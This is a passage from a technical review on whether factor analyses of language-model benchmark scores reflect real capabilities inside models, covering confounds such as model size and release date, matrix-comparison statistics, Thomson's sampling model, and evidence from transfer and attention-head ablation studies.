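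Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. Its predictions were more accurate than forecasts based on computation or model size, and they covered some tasks on which performance had seemed to jump unpredictably. However, the components need not be abilities for the predictions to be accurate, because a component that tracked only the general quality of training would also help.

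Kearns tested whether factors predict better than components, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. He left out one task at a time and predicted the top 20% of its scores from the lower 80%. The average squared error was 1.156 with factors that took model size into account and 1.473 with components, but the difference was not statistically significant. One task, Temporal sequences, accounted for about 70% of the difference.

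### Taking out model size

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis of the same 19 tasks, the strongest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loadings on 15 tasks. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor. When he subtracted the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

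A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and model size explains less than half of the variation in the strongest factor. The tasks must therefore have something else in common, which could be an ability, similar training or their multiple-choice format.

Kearns also built a model in which size affects the factors and the factors affect the scores. Before fitting it, he transformed each score roughly as

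b′ = log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. If c is zero, a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the transformed score, and a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. The transformation gives more weight to differences near the top, where raw scores are squeezed together.

In this model, no factor dominates. The three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory. But the transformed scores give almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, without size in the model. The dominant factor disappeared because of the transformation, so its disappearance is not evidence about size.

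The three factors may also partly reflect how hard the tasks are. The first factor rises in fairly small models and loads on simple tasks such as counting objects. The third appears mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks that need several steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns interprets these as different capabilities, but a single ability could produce a similar pattern if scores on easy tasks began to improve in small models and scores on hard tasks only in large ones.

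### Taking out release date

Companies often do not publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. He took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, with 421 configurations that had enough scores. A configuration is one model at one level of reasoning effort. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which measure professional or multi-step work with tools.

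A shared trend over time can make otherwise unrelated benchmarks correlate. If release date explained half the variance in each of two benchmarks, that alone would give them a correlation of 0.5. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variance in the strongest factor. Parallel analysis kept only that factor. A single factor accounts for all the shared variance in its model by definition, so Zhu calculated the factor's share from a three-factor model, where it was 74.5%.

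Subtracting the effect of release date from every benchmark lowered the share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no real drop. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports that the drop did not meet it. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one overall average. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work, the average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but larger than chance would explain, and most of the other eight benchmarks also showed a gain. The advantage of three factors appeared with linear methods but reversed with tree-based methods, which were less accurate here.

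These results can both be right, because parallel analysis can miss a weak second dimension that still helps with prediction. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required for a second factor. In the example with mathematics and reading, the second eigenvalue was 0.52, even though the narrower factors were real.

### Abilities or traces of training?

A factor that tracks size or date can still measure ability. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because both improve with age. Older pupils do know more words and more arithmetic, but the correlation does not show that the two subjects rely on one ability. One could test that by comparing pupils of the same age.

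Kearns and Zhu make the corresponding comparison for models, and scores on different benchmarks remain related. This counts against explaining the general factor by size alone or date alone. The result does not establish a common ability, because models of the same size and date can still differ in the quality of their training data and in how much post-training they received. Better data may raise scores in law, mathematics and programming together, even if the model answers each kind of question in a different way.

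Adjusting scores for model size or release date can also remove some of the ability that researchers want to measure. If larger models reason better, and reasoning helps on every benchmark, subtracting the effect of size removes part of that reasoning ability. Zhu points out that the part of the scores associated with release date includes real progress. Both studies are observational, so neither shows how much of the general factor is due to size or date. The factors also describe how models differ, which may not match how any one model organises its tasks.

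### Which models are in the sample

Factor analysis normally treats the rows of the table as independent cases, but many language models are versions of one another. Fifty fine-tuned copies of a model that is good at programming and poor at law would add its profile to the table fifty times, and that profile could look like a factor. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to limit this repetition. Kearns kept nearly all the models on a leaderboard where 4,576 models had only 64 architectures.

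The choice can change the result considerably. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the strongest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after adjusting for date grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points, enough to meet his threshold. He kept the original analysis as the main one because he considered it more conservative, and because the alternative met the threshold with fewer models (89 instead of 96).

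The strength of the general factor also depends on how varied the models are. Suppose two benchmarks each have 0.8 units of shared variance and 0.2 units of their own, so they correlate at 0.8. In a sample of more similar models, the shared variance might fall to 0.2 while each benchmark's own variance stayed the same. The correlation would then be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A table that mixes tiny models with very large ones will tend to show a stronger general factor than a table of the best models from one month.

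There is also a selection effect, because companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. Kearns therefore doubts that language models form the kind of stable population that psychologists assume when they study people.

### Faulty, leaked and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark score can rise because the model was trained on the questions, a problem called contamination. If this affects one benchmark, factor analysis can assign the extra variance to that benchmark alone. But if the same models were trained on questions from several benchmarks, their scores on all of them will rise together. The analysis may then produce a factor that looks like a narrow ability but reflects which models were trained on the leaked questions.

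Wrong answer keys add noise that hides real relationships if they affect some models' scores more than others. This is most serious when the best models are only a few points apart. Errors that lower every model's score by the same amount do not change any correlation.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it can barely separate them. If all models scored 100%, their scores would have no variance, and the correlations with other benchmarks would be undefined. An ability can therefore disappear from a factor analysis because every model in the sample has mastered it. Zhu cites Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

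Replacing old benchmarks with new ones keeps some variance in the scores but changes what they measure. The leaderboard that Kearns used closed in March 2025 because its six benchmarks did not measure newer reasoning and agent abilities. Factors from its tasks may differ from those from Zhu's 2026 benchmarks because the models changed, the tests changed, or both.

### Rating what each question requires

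Another approach starts from the benchmark questions and does not need a large sample of models. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) chose 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, including working memory and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think). Each capability has a written scale with six levels of demand, from 0 (not required) to 5 (a very high level required). A language model uses these scales to rate every benchmark question, and the researchers estimate a system's capabilities from the levels at which it starts to fail.

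They compare this to the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can make a prediction for any height. If we know only that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts, we can predict little about the next jump unless we also know how high the bar was. Similarly, a model that answers most questions up to level 3 on working memory but fails at level 4 would probably struggle with a new level 4 task, even if its average score was high.

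Factor scores are relative to the other models in the table, so adding a much stronger model lowers the other models' scores. A demand-based profile does not depend on the other models, so researchers can make one for a single system. Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems and found that scores differed more between capabilities than between model families. A general factor would not show the differences between capabilities, since it gives each system only one number.

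However, the method assumes the 18 capabilities, so it cannot discover that two of them are really one. It also depends on a language model's ratings of the questions, which seems circular when the questions are for language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that human experts wrote the scales and the rating model only applies them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a question that looks demanding to a person may be easy for a model trained on many like it.

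Capabilities can also be hard to separate if questions that require a lot of reasoning usually require a lot of memory too. With ratings made in advance, researchers can see this overlap before they test any model and add questions that require only one of the two. In a factor analysis of total scores, the overlap would appear only as a high correlation.

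## How could the two structures be compared?

Researchers could build two similarity matrices for the same set of tasks. One would hold the similarity between each pair of task vectors in a single model, and the other would hold the correlation between each pair of tasks' scores across many models. If the pairs that rank high in one matrix also rank high in the other, the two structures agree to that extent. No published study appears to have made this comparison directly. The calculation is easy, but a shared prompt format can produce a false match, and a match across only a few tasks would not be convincing. More fundamentally, the comparison relates differences between models to the internal representations of a single model.

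### Choosing the tasks

Every task needs both a vector and a set of scores. Large benchmarks such as MMLU have many published scores, but they mix too many operations for one vector. Short tasks such as naming capitals have reliable vectors, but good models get nearly all the answers right, which leaves few differences to correlate. A workable set might contain 20 to 40 tasks that each involve one kind of operation and are hard enough that models' scores differ. Researchers would probably have to run the models on these tasks themselves.

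The scores must also show some structure of their own. Kearns describes two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a history quiz, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability to compare with the vectors.

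The vectors can come only from open models, because extracting them requires access to a model's weights or hidden states, but the score matrix can include closed models because it requires only their answers. The model that supplies the vectors must be able to do all the tasks, since a vector from a task it fails may represent a misunderstanding of that task. Researchers should also choose the type of vector and the layer in advance, because if they try twenty combinations and report the best, they are likely to find a match by chance.

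### Comparing two matrices

It makes more sense to compare ranks than raw values, because a cosine of 0.3 between vectors does not mean the same as a correlation of 0.3 between scores. Representational similarity analysis, which Opiełka and colleagues used to select attention heads, compares ranks. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, used it to compare networks trained on 20 different vision tasks. They showed every network the same 500 images and built a matrix for each network of how differently it represented each pair of images, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the two representations. They then took the rank correlation between two networks' matrices as the similarity of their tasks. This last step uses only the matrices, so the method works even if the networks' representations have different lengths.

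To compare task vectors with scores, one uses tasks in place of images, with one matrix from the vectors and one from the scores. For t tasks, each matrix has n = t(t − 1)/2 different pairs. If no two pairs tie, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two matrices. Here is an invented example with four tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Cosine of vectors (rank) | Correlation of scores (rank) | d² |
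|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, algebra | 0.62 (1) | 0.80 (2) | 1 |
| Antonyms, synonyms | 0.55 (2) | 0.85 (1) | 1 |
| Algebra, antonyms | 0.31 (3) | 0.66 (4) | 1 |
| Algebra, synonyms | 0.24 (4) | 0.70 (3) | 1 |
| Arithmetic, antonyms | 0.20 (5) | 0.60 (5) | 0 |
| Arithmetic, synonyms | 0.15 (6) | 0.58 (6) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. This is a high correlation, but the six pairs are not independent, because each task appears in three of them. One badly extracted vector would change three entries.

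The Mantel test allows for this by shuffling the task labels instead of the individual entries. It keeps one matrix fixed, rearranges the rows and columns of the other in the same way, and recalculates ρ. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a ρ at least as high as the real one. Four labels can be arranged in 24 ways. Two of these give a ρ of at least 0.89: the real arrangement and the one that swaps antonyms with synonyms. So p = 2/24, or 0.083. Shuffling the six entries freely would have given 12/720, or 0.017, which overstates the evidence. With more than about ten tasks, there are too many arrangements to try them all, but a random sample of several thousand is enough.

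### How many tasks and models?

Suppose both matrices show only which tasks belong together, with high values within groups and low values between them. Six tasks can be split into two groups of three in 10 ways, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the six and this counts each split twice. Even a perfect match would therefore arise by chance one time in ten. Nine tasks can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways, so a perfect match has a p-value of 1/280.

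Real data will rarely match perfectly. The last column of the table gives the p-value if two tasks from different groups have changed places.

| Tasks | Possible splits | p for a perfect match | p with two tasks exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, in two groups of 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 8, in two groups of 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| 9, in three groups of 3 | 280 | 0.0036 | 0.10 |
| 12, in three groups of 4 | 5,775 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

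Nine tasks are therefore enough only if the two groupings match exactly, while twelve are enough even if one pair of tasks is swapped between groups. Graded similarities contain more information than group membership, and the labels of six tasks can be arranged in 720 ways, whereas the tasks can be split into two groups of three in only 10. But a test that depends on small differences between similarities needs precise estimates of those similarities.

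The number of models limits that precision. With m independent models, the standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√m. In the earlier example with mathematics and reading benchmarks, the correlations were 0.80 within a subject and 0.64 between subjects. The standard error of the lower correlation is about 0.13 with 20 models, almost as large as the difference of 0.16 that the test has to detect, and about 0.04 with 200 models. Counting near-copies of one model as separate models would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

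### Ruling out a false match

A match can arise without any shared skill if something else groups the tasks the same way in both matrices. Suppose six tasks are multiple-choice and six are open-ended. The vectors may well group by format, as Opiełka and colleagues found. Models that are bad at answering with a letter will do badly on all six multiple-choice tasks, so the scores group by format too. Twelve tasks can be split into two groups of six in 462 ways, so the match would have a p-value of about 0.002.

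The kind of answer can have the same effect, for instance if some tasks require numbers and others French words, and so can the topic. A model trained on little geography will do worse on both capitals and currencies, and the vectors for these tasks may be close just because their prompts all mention countries. The best protection is to vary the format, kind of answer and topic independently of the supposed skills, testing every skill in both formats and on several topics.

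Some overlap will remain, and researchers can measure it with a third matrix. A text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector that represents its meaning, could provide one from the tasks' prompts. If x is the vector matrix, y the score matrix and z the text matrix, the correlation between x and y that z does not account for is

r(xy without z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)] / √{[1 − r(xz)²][1 − r(yz)²]}

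If the vectors and scores correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with the text matrix at 0.60, the partial correlation controlling for text is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. The prompt text alone could therefore account for more than half of the apparent match. An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful baseline, since any structure in its hidden states comes from the prompts and not from training.

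Difficulty is harder to deal with. Tasks that are too hard for most models have noisy scores, and their vectors may be noisy too, so they will have low similarities with everything in both matrices. The general factor can also distort the comparison. Suppose two benchmarks load 0.9 on it, two others load 0.5, and the four have nothing else in common. The correlations are then 0.81 within the first pair, 0.25 within the second and 0.45 between the pairs. The first pair looks closely related only because both benchmarks measure the general factor more cleanly. Removing the factor reduces all these correlations to zero, but it may also remove a real common ability, so researchers should run the comparison both with and without the factor.

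### The highest match one could expect

Two noisy matrices cannot correlate perfectly even if the structures behind them are identical. To estimate the upper limit, called the noise ceiling, one can extract every vector twice from separate sets of examples and correlate the two resulting matrices. For the scores, one can split the models into two halves, with each model family kept on one side. The highest correlation to expect between vectors and scores is approximately

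ρ(max) ≈ √[ρ(vectors, repeated) × ρ(scores, repeated)]

If these repeat correlations are 0.81 and 0.49, the ceiling is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.32 would be about half of the maximum possible. The ceiling is slightly too low if the repeat correlations come from splitting the available data in half.

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure with vectors from several model families. If each of two models' vector matrices correlates at 0.9 with itself when the measurement is repeated, but the two matrices correlate at only 0.3 with each other, the models organise the tasks differently. There is then no common internal structure to compare with the scores, and a match between one model's vectors and the scores could be an accident of that model.

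### A causal version

Similar vectors need not have similar effects, so a stronger test would use the vectors. One would inject the vector for task A while the model does task B, and calculate

effect(A → B) = score on B with A's vector − score on B with a random vector of the same length

If the capability factors correspond to something in the model, each task's vector should help most on tasks with similar loadings. The comparison should use loadings on the narrower factors, because nearly all tasks load on the general factor.

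For activation-space vectors, however, the opposite of the prediction may occur. An antonym vector makes the model produce antonyms, which ruins its performance on synonyms even if both tasks require the same knowledge of word meanings. Hendel and colleagues' gerund vector likewise overrode the past tense, another verb task. A better test would inject only what the tasks in a group have in common. To test algebra, for example, one could average the vectors of the other mathematics tasks and subtract the average over all tasks. The resulting vector should help with algebra if the group shares a usable component, and the algebra prompts would affect it only through the overall average.

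Weight task vectors avoid part of this problem, because fine-tuning can improve how well a model does a task as well as change which task it does. With a scaling factor of 1, the test amounts to fine-tuning on A and testing on B. Dwivedi and Roig note that measures based on transfer are not symmetric, unlike their own similarity measure. For example, training on algebra may help arithmetic more than training on arithmetic helps algebra, and a factor analysis cannot represent this difference.

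Either kind of vector may also help only by getting the model to answer in the right form, as Ding and colleagues' vectors did on questions about pictures. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the probabilities of valid answers. They could then shuffle the task labels again to test whether effects within groups exceed those between groups.

### Differences between models and the inside of one

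Even in a well-controlled test, the two structures need not match, because they are different things. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives an example with typing. People make more errors when they have to type faster than usual, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because good typists are both quicker and more accurate. Speed and accuracy are therefore negatively related within a person but positively related between people.

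Psychologists have long argued about what this means for factors such as general intelligence. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) restates the position he took with Mellenbergh and Van Heerden in 2003, that differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores between people, although intelligence has no causal role within any one person. In 2003 they imagined Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out rules and adds 5 and 8. Intelligence is not a further step in this process. Two equally intelligent people may also fail the same question for different reasons, such as poor memory in one and trouble with spatial rotation in the other.

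Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom replied that Weinberger had clearly spelled out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. For language models, the corresponding assumption would be that a capability factor refers to the same component or process in each model.

Peter Molenaar made a more mathematical argument in 2004. As Borsboom and Haslbeck explain, statistical patterns within one person over time agree with patterns between people only if the process is ergodic. An ergodic process must be stationary, which rules out trends, and homogeneous, meaning the same process generates everyone's behaviour. According to *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. Language models are not obviously more likely to meet them, since their scores rise during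 training and they differ in architecture and data.

The gap is wider here than in Molenaar's argument, which concerned two patterns of variation in the same measurements. A set of task vectors is not a pattern of variation at all. Suppose, to simplify, that a model's score on task i is a weighted sum of its abilities:

s(i) = wᵢ · a

The vector a says how good the model is at each ability, and wᵢ says how much the task uses each one. If C contains the variances and covariances of the abilities across models, the correlation between two tasks' scores is

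r(i, j) = wᵢᵀCwⱼ / √[(wᵢᵀCwᵢ)(wⱼᵀCwⱼ)]

Without C, this would be the cosine similarity of wᵢ and wⱼ. The score correlations therefore depend both on which abilities the tasks use and on how the models in the sample differ. Suppose one task uses the first two of three abilities, (1, 1, 0), and another uses the last two, (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5 in every model, but their score correlation can take almost any value, depending on the sample.

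| How the models differ | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| All three abilities vary equally and independently | 0.5 |
| Only the shared ability varies | 1 |
| Only the two unshared abilities vary, independently | 0 |
| All three abilities rise and fall together | 1 |

The last row shows that if some companies simply have better data for everything, even two tasks that share no abilities would have perfectly correlated scores. The model also makes the generous assumption that vector similarity measures how much the abilities used by two tasks overlap. A function vector may specify what to do without containing any of the abilities needed to do it.

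### A general factor without a general ability

The strongest factor in benchmark scores may not correspond to any single thing inside a model. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show how this can happen. Charles Spearman had argued that scores on mental tests correlate in a particular pattern because all the tests draw on one general ability. Thomson built ten imaginary tests from 145 independent factors, each represented by a die. Of these, 109 belonged to a single test and 36 to several, but none to more than five. A pupil's score on a test was the sum of its dice.

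Two tests correlate in this system only because they share dice:

r = shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary pupils and applied Spearman's test for a general factor. Spearman's test should give a value of 1 if such a factor exists. It gave 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set of tests with a real general factor. Thomson calculated that even a thousand pupils would not be enough to tell the two sets apart.

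He concluded only that these correlations could not settle whether general ability exists. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) explains that any set of positively correlated tests must, by algebra, produce a general factor. In a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five variables, the strongest factor explained 47% of the variance on average. General factors in language models' scores explain more than that because the correlations are stronger, but Thomson's tests would also correlate strongly if they shared most of their dice. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) adds that a sampling model like Thomson's can match the correlations of any factor model arbitrarily closely.

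Language model benchmarks could easily be like Thomson's tests. Answering a question may require hundreds of separate facts, attention heads and formatting habits, and two benchmarks will correlate if they share many of them. Thomson's formula also gives the cosine similarity between two lists, one for each test, that mark each die as used (1) or unused (0). This is the case in the first row of the table above, where all abilities vary equally and independently. So if task vectors recorded which abilities each task uses, their cosine similarities could match the score correlations perfectly, even if the scores had a strong general factor and the model had no general ability. A match would therefore not show that the factors exist as units inside the model.

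### What the comparison can still show

*Measuring mental capacity* compares an updated version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds that the two cannot be told apart statistically from test scores alone, although they imply very different things about how the brain works. With language models, researchers can look for the difference inside the model by disabling components. If one component serves all tasks, disabling it should harm all of them, whereas if the tasks use overlapping sets of many components, disabling any one should harm only the tasks that use it.

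This is close to Borsboom and Haslbeck's answer to Molenaar. They accept that we generally cannot infer the structure within individuals directly from differences between them. But a precise theory can make predictions at both levels, and evidence from either level can count against it. For example, we learned that smoking causes cancer, a process within individuals, largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers.

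Scores on different mathematical tasks might be correlated across models because the tasks share a component whose quality differs between models. If so, the tasks' vectors should overlap, disabling the component should harm performance on all the tasks, and models with a better version of it should score higher on all of them. Alternatively, the scores might be correlated only because some companies collect more mathematical data, which gives no reason to expect the vectors to overlap. If the vectors are reliable and don't overlap, that would be evidence against the first explanation but not the second.

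Researchers can also narrow the gap between the two levels in ways that are impossible with people. They could take the scores from many fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model and the vectors from the pre-trained model. These versions share most of their weights, so they are more likely to do the tasks in the same way. Or researchers could disable a random selection of attention heads in one model, test it on every task, and repeat this a few hundred times with a new random selection each time. Tasks whose scores fall together probably depend on the same heads. The correlations between these scores would form a third matrix, drawn from a single model. If this matrix matched the vectors but not the correlations across models, the mismatch between the vectors and the cross-model correlations would probably come from differences between models, not from the vectors.

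If the match survives the controls, the similarity of tasks inside one model helps predict which scores vary together across models. Shared components would then be a more plausible explanation of the narrower factors, especially if the causal test supported it, but Thomson's overlapping abilities could also produce the match. If the match disappeared when researchers removed the general factor, it would provide little evidence about separate skills, and even less if it disappeared when they controlled for format or text similarity.

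A partial match is the most likely result and the hardest to interpret. The vectors might separate translation from grammar while the scores combine them in one language factor. The two structures could then still agree, with the vectors showing more detail. They might also match on mathematics tasks but not on language tasks. Researchers would have to predict such patterns in advance, because almost any two matrices agree in some places.

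A mismatch means little if the noise ceiling is low. If the ceiling is high, a mismatch would show that this type of vector and this sample of models give different arrangements of the tasks. The factors could still predict scores on new benchmarks, and the vectors could still control the model's behaviour, but it would be wrong to infer one structure from the other.

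## What do existing comparisons of internal similarity with performance show?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have compared the similarity of task vectors with capability factors derived from benchmark scores. The closest studies compare how similar tasks are inside a model with how much training on one task helps another. Studies that disable parts of a model and measure which abilities suffer are less relevant, and studies that correlate a single internal measure per model with benchmark scores are the least relevant.

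### Similarity and transfer in vision

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Taskonomy, a 2018 project, measured transfer between vision tasks by training a network on each task and testing how useful it was for the others. This takes a lot of computation, so Dwivedi and Roig tested whether their similarity matrix, which needs no further training, agrees with Taskonomy's measurements.

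Across the 17 tasks that could be compared, the two matrices had a rank correlation of 0.65. For each task, the ranking of the other tasks by similarity correlated with transfer at 0.76 on average. The most similar network was the best starting point for 7 of the 17 tasks and one of the best five for 16 of them. A network chosen at random from the 16 candidates would be one of the best five for only about 5 tasks.

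Much of this agreement may come from a broad division of the tasks into 2D, 3D and semantic ones. Dwivedi and Roig also used similarity to rank the networks as starting points for a new task, labelling every pixel in a different set of photographs. Four networks near the top of the ranking scored between 0.649 and 0.653 after training, while two near the bottom scored 0.59. Similarity distinguished good starting points from bad ones, but the good ones scored so alike that there was little difference to predict among them.

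The result also depends on which data are compared. In the first block of layers, the networks' representations were similar for nearly all the tasks. When Dwivedi and Roig compared the tasks' correct outputs instead of the networks' representations, the tasks grouped by the form of the output. Each task had its own network, so the study does not show how one model arranges many tasks.

### Trained prompts

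Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, used prompt tuning, which leaves a language model's weights fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors that goes before the input. Subtracting the sequence's random starting values from its trained values gives a task prompt vector. They trained prompts for eleven tasks on a single model, T5-base, using three random starting points for each task.

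They report that cosines between these vectors match both task relatedness and transfer more closely than cosines between the trained prompts do. One likely reason is that a trained prompt still contains its starting point, which can make unrelated tasks look alike, as the shared offset in hidden states does.

The evidence about transfer is weak. In the main text, Belanec and colleagues compare heat maps without calculating a correlation. Their performance figure also shows interference rather than transfer, since it reports how much of its original performance the model keeps on two tasks after the researchers add the two vectors.

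The cosine similarities also partly reflect the form of the data. MNLI and QNLI both test whether one text supports another, but in T5-base each was more similar to QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, than to the other. QNLI and QQP both contain questions. The pattern did not necessarily hold in the Llama and DeepSeek models tested.

Vectors trained for the same task from different starting points did not always point in the same direction, yet most worked about equally well. A low cosine between the vectors for two different tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between two vectors for the same task. Belanec and colleagues provide this baseline.

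### Dialogue games

The study closest to this question, *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026), uses weight task vectors in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B separately on 15 tasks, each a player's role in one of nine games. They then had each fine-tuned model play all 15 roles and measured its improvement over the original model.

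They compared the task vectors by cosine and by subspace overlap. For each weight matrix, they took the five strongest input directions of each task's update as the columns of a matrix V, and calculated

overlap = (1/5) × the sum of the squared entries of VᵢᵀVⱼ

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap was 0.41 for two roles in the same game and 0.24 for roles in different games, compared with about 0.0015 expected by chance. The vectors therefore contain clear information about which game the model trained on.

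They found almost no relation to transfer. The table shows the five pairs they selected, with improvements in points out of 100.

| Task A | Task B | Cosine | Overlap | Gain on B from training on A | Gain on A from training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions to draw a grid | Finding out whether two grids match | 0.129 | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Giving instructions to draw a grid | Describing a grid | 0.023 | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
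| Giving instructions to draw a grid | Picking out a described grid | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Finding out whether two grids match | Picking out a described grid | 0.022 | 0.133 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| Giving clues in Taboo | Guessing the word in Taboo | 0.074 | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |

Training helped in both directions for one of the two most similar pairs and hurt in both directions for the other. The largest gain, 20 points, came from a pair with a cosine similarity of only 0.023.

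Five selected pairs are weak evidence for a general conclusion, though. The 15 tasks form 105 pairs, and Momentè and colleagues do not report how similarity correlates with transfer across all of them. They used only cases where training had not changed the share of games a model completes, because a change in that share makes the quality score ambiguous.

Cosine and overlap are symmetric, so they cannot predict that training on A helps with B while training on B harms A. At best, they could predict the average of the two effects. For the pair with effects of +20.0 and −12.9 points, that average is 3.6 points. Dwivedi and Roig partly avoided this problem by ranking possible starting points separately for each task.

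A more basic problem may be that the vector most similar to a task's own is not always the most useful for that task. Training on the guesser's role in the word game Codenames raised the model's score in that role by 22 points. Training it to answer yes-or-no questions in another guessing game raised the same score by 50 points, although some of this gain may come from a change in which games it completed. No vector is more similar to a task's vector than that vector itself, so if the larger gain is real, a less similar vector was more useful.

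### Why transfer is not enough

Even a reliable link between similarity and transfer would not show that task vectors agree with capability factors, because the factors come from differences in scores between models. Scores on two benchmarks may rise together across models even if training on one does not improve performance on the other.

Suppose vector similarity correlates with transfer at 0.65, as representational similarity did in the vision study, and transfer correlates with the score correlations at 0.65 as well. The correlation between vector similarity and score correlations must then lie within

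0.65² ± (1 − 0.65²)

This range runs from −0.155 to 1, so the two could be unrelated. None of these transfer studies measured how well transfer matches the factors in benchmark scores.

### Heads that particular abilities need

Disabling parts of a model can show whether two tasks depend on the same components. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that matter most for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so finding the five most important by testing every head in five rounds takes 5,120 evaluations. They instead disabled random sets of heads and fitted

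y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Each entry of y is the model's score in one evaluation, and the matching row of Φ marks which heads were disabled. The vector x contains the estimated effect of disabling each head. A penalty sets most entries of x to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter, so 100 to 400 evaluations were enough.

They then disabled the five most important heads for each ability in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The table shows the range of losses across the models, in percentage points. The general score averages HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

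| Ability | Loss on the ability | Loss on the general score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the attention heads identified using GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Disabling the heads identified using that test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. The model therefore relies on some of the same heads for both tests, as one would expect if they measure the same ability.

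These heads do not contain the whole ability. When Bair and colleagues kept only the important heads and disabled most of the others, the model did badly. Two heads accounted for most of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's performance on GSM8K. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Without them, the model may fail because it cannot retrieve the numbers, even if its other mathematical abilities are intact.

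Two benchmarks can also depend on the same attention head because they share a format. MMLU and WMDP are both multiple-choice tests of knowledge, in WMDP's case hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues found that disabling a single head in the two smallest Llama models reduced accuracy on both tests to about the level of guessing, while average accuracy on HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge hardly changed. They found no such head in the 8-billion-weight model.

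### Universal heads and the general factor

Bair and colleagues also found universal heads, which matter for several abilities and mostly lie in the first two layers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they disabled one of these heads. They number layers and heads from zero.

| Model and head | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing and rhyming | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
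| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 1, head 29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 0, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |

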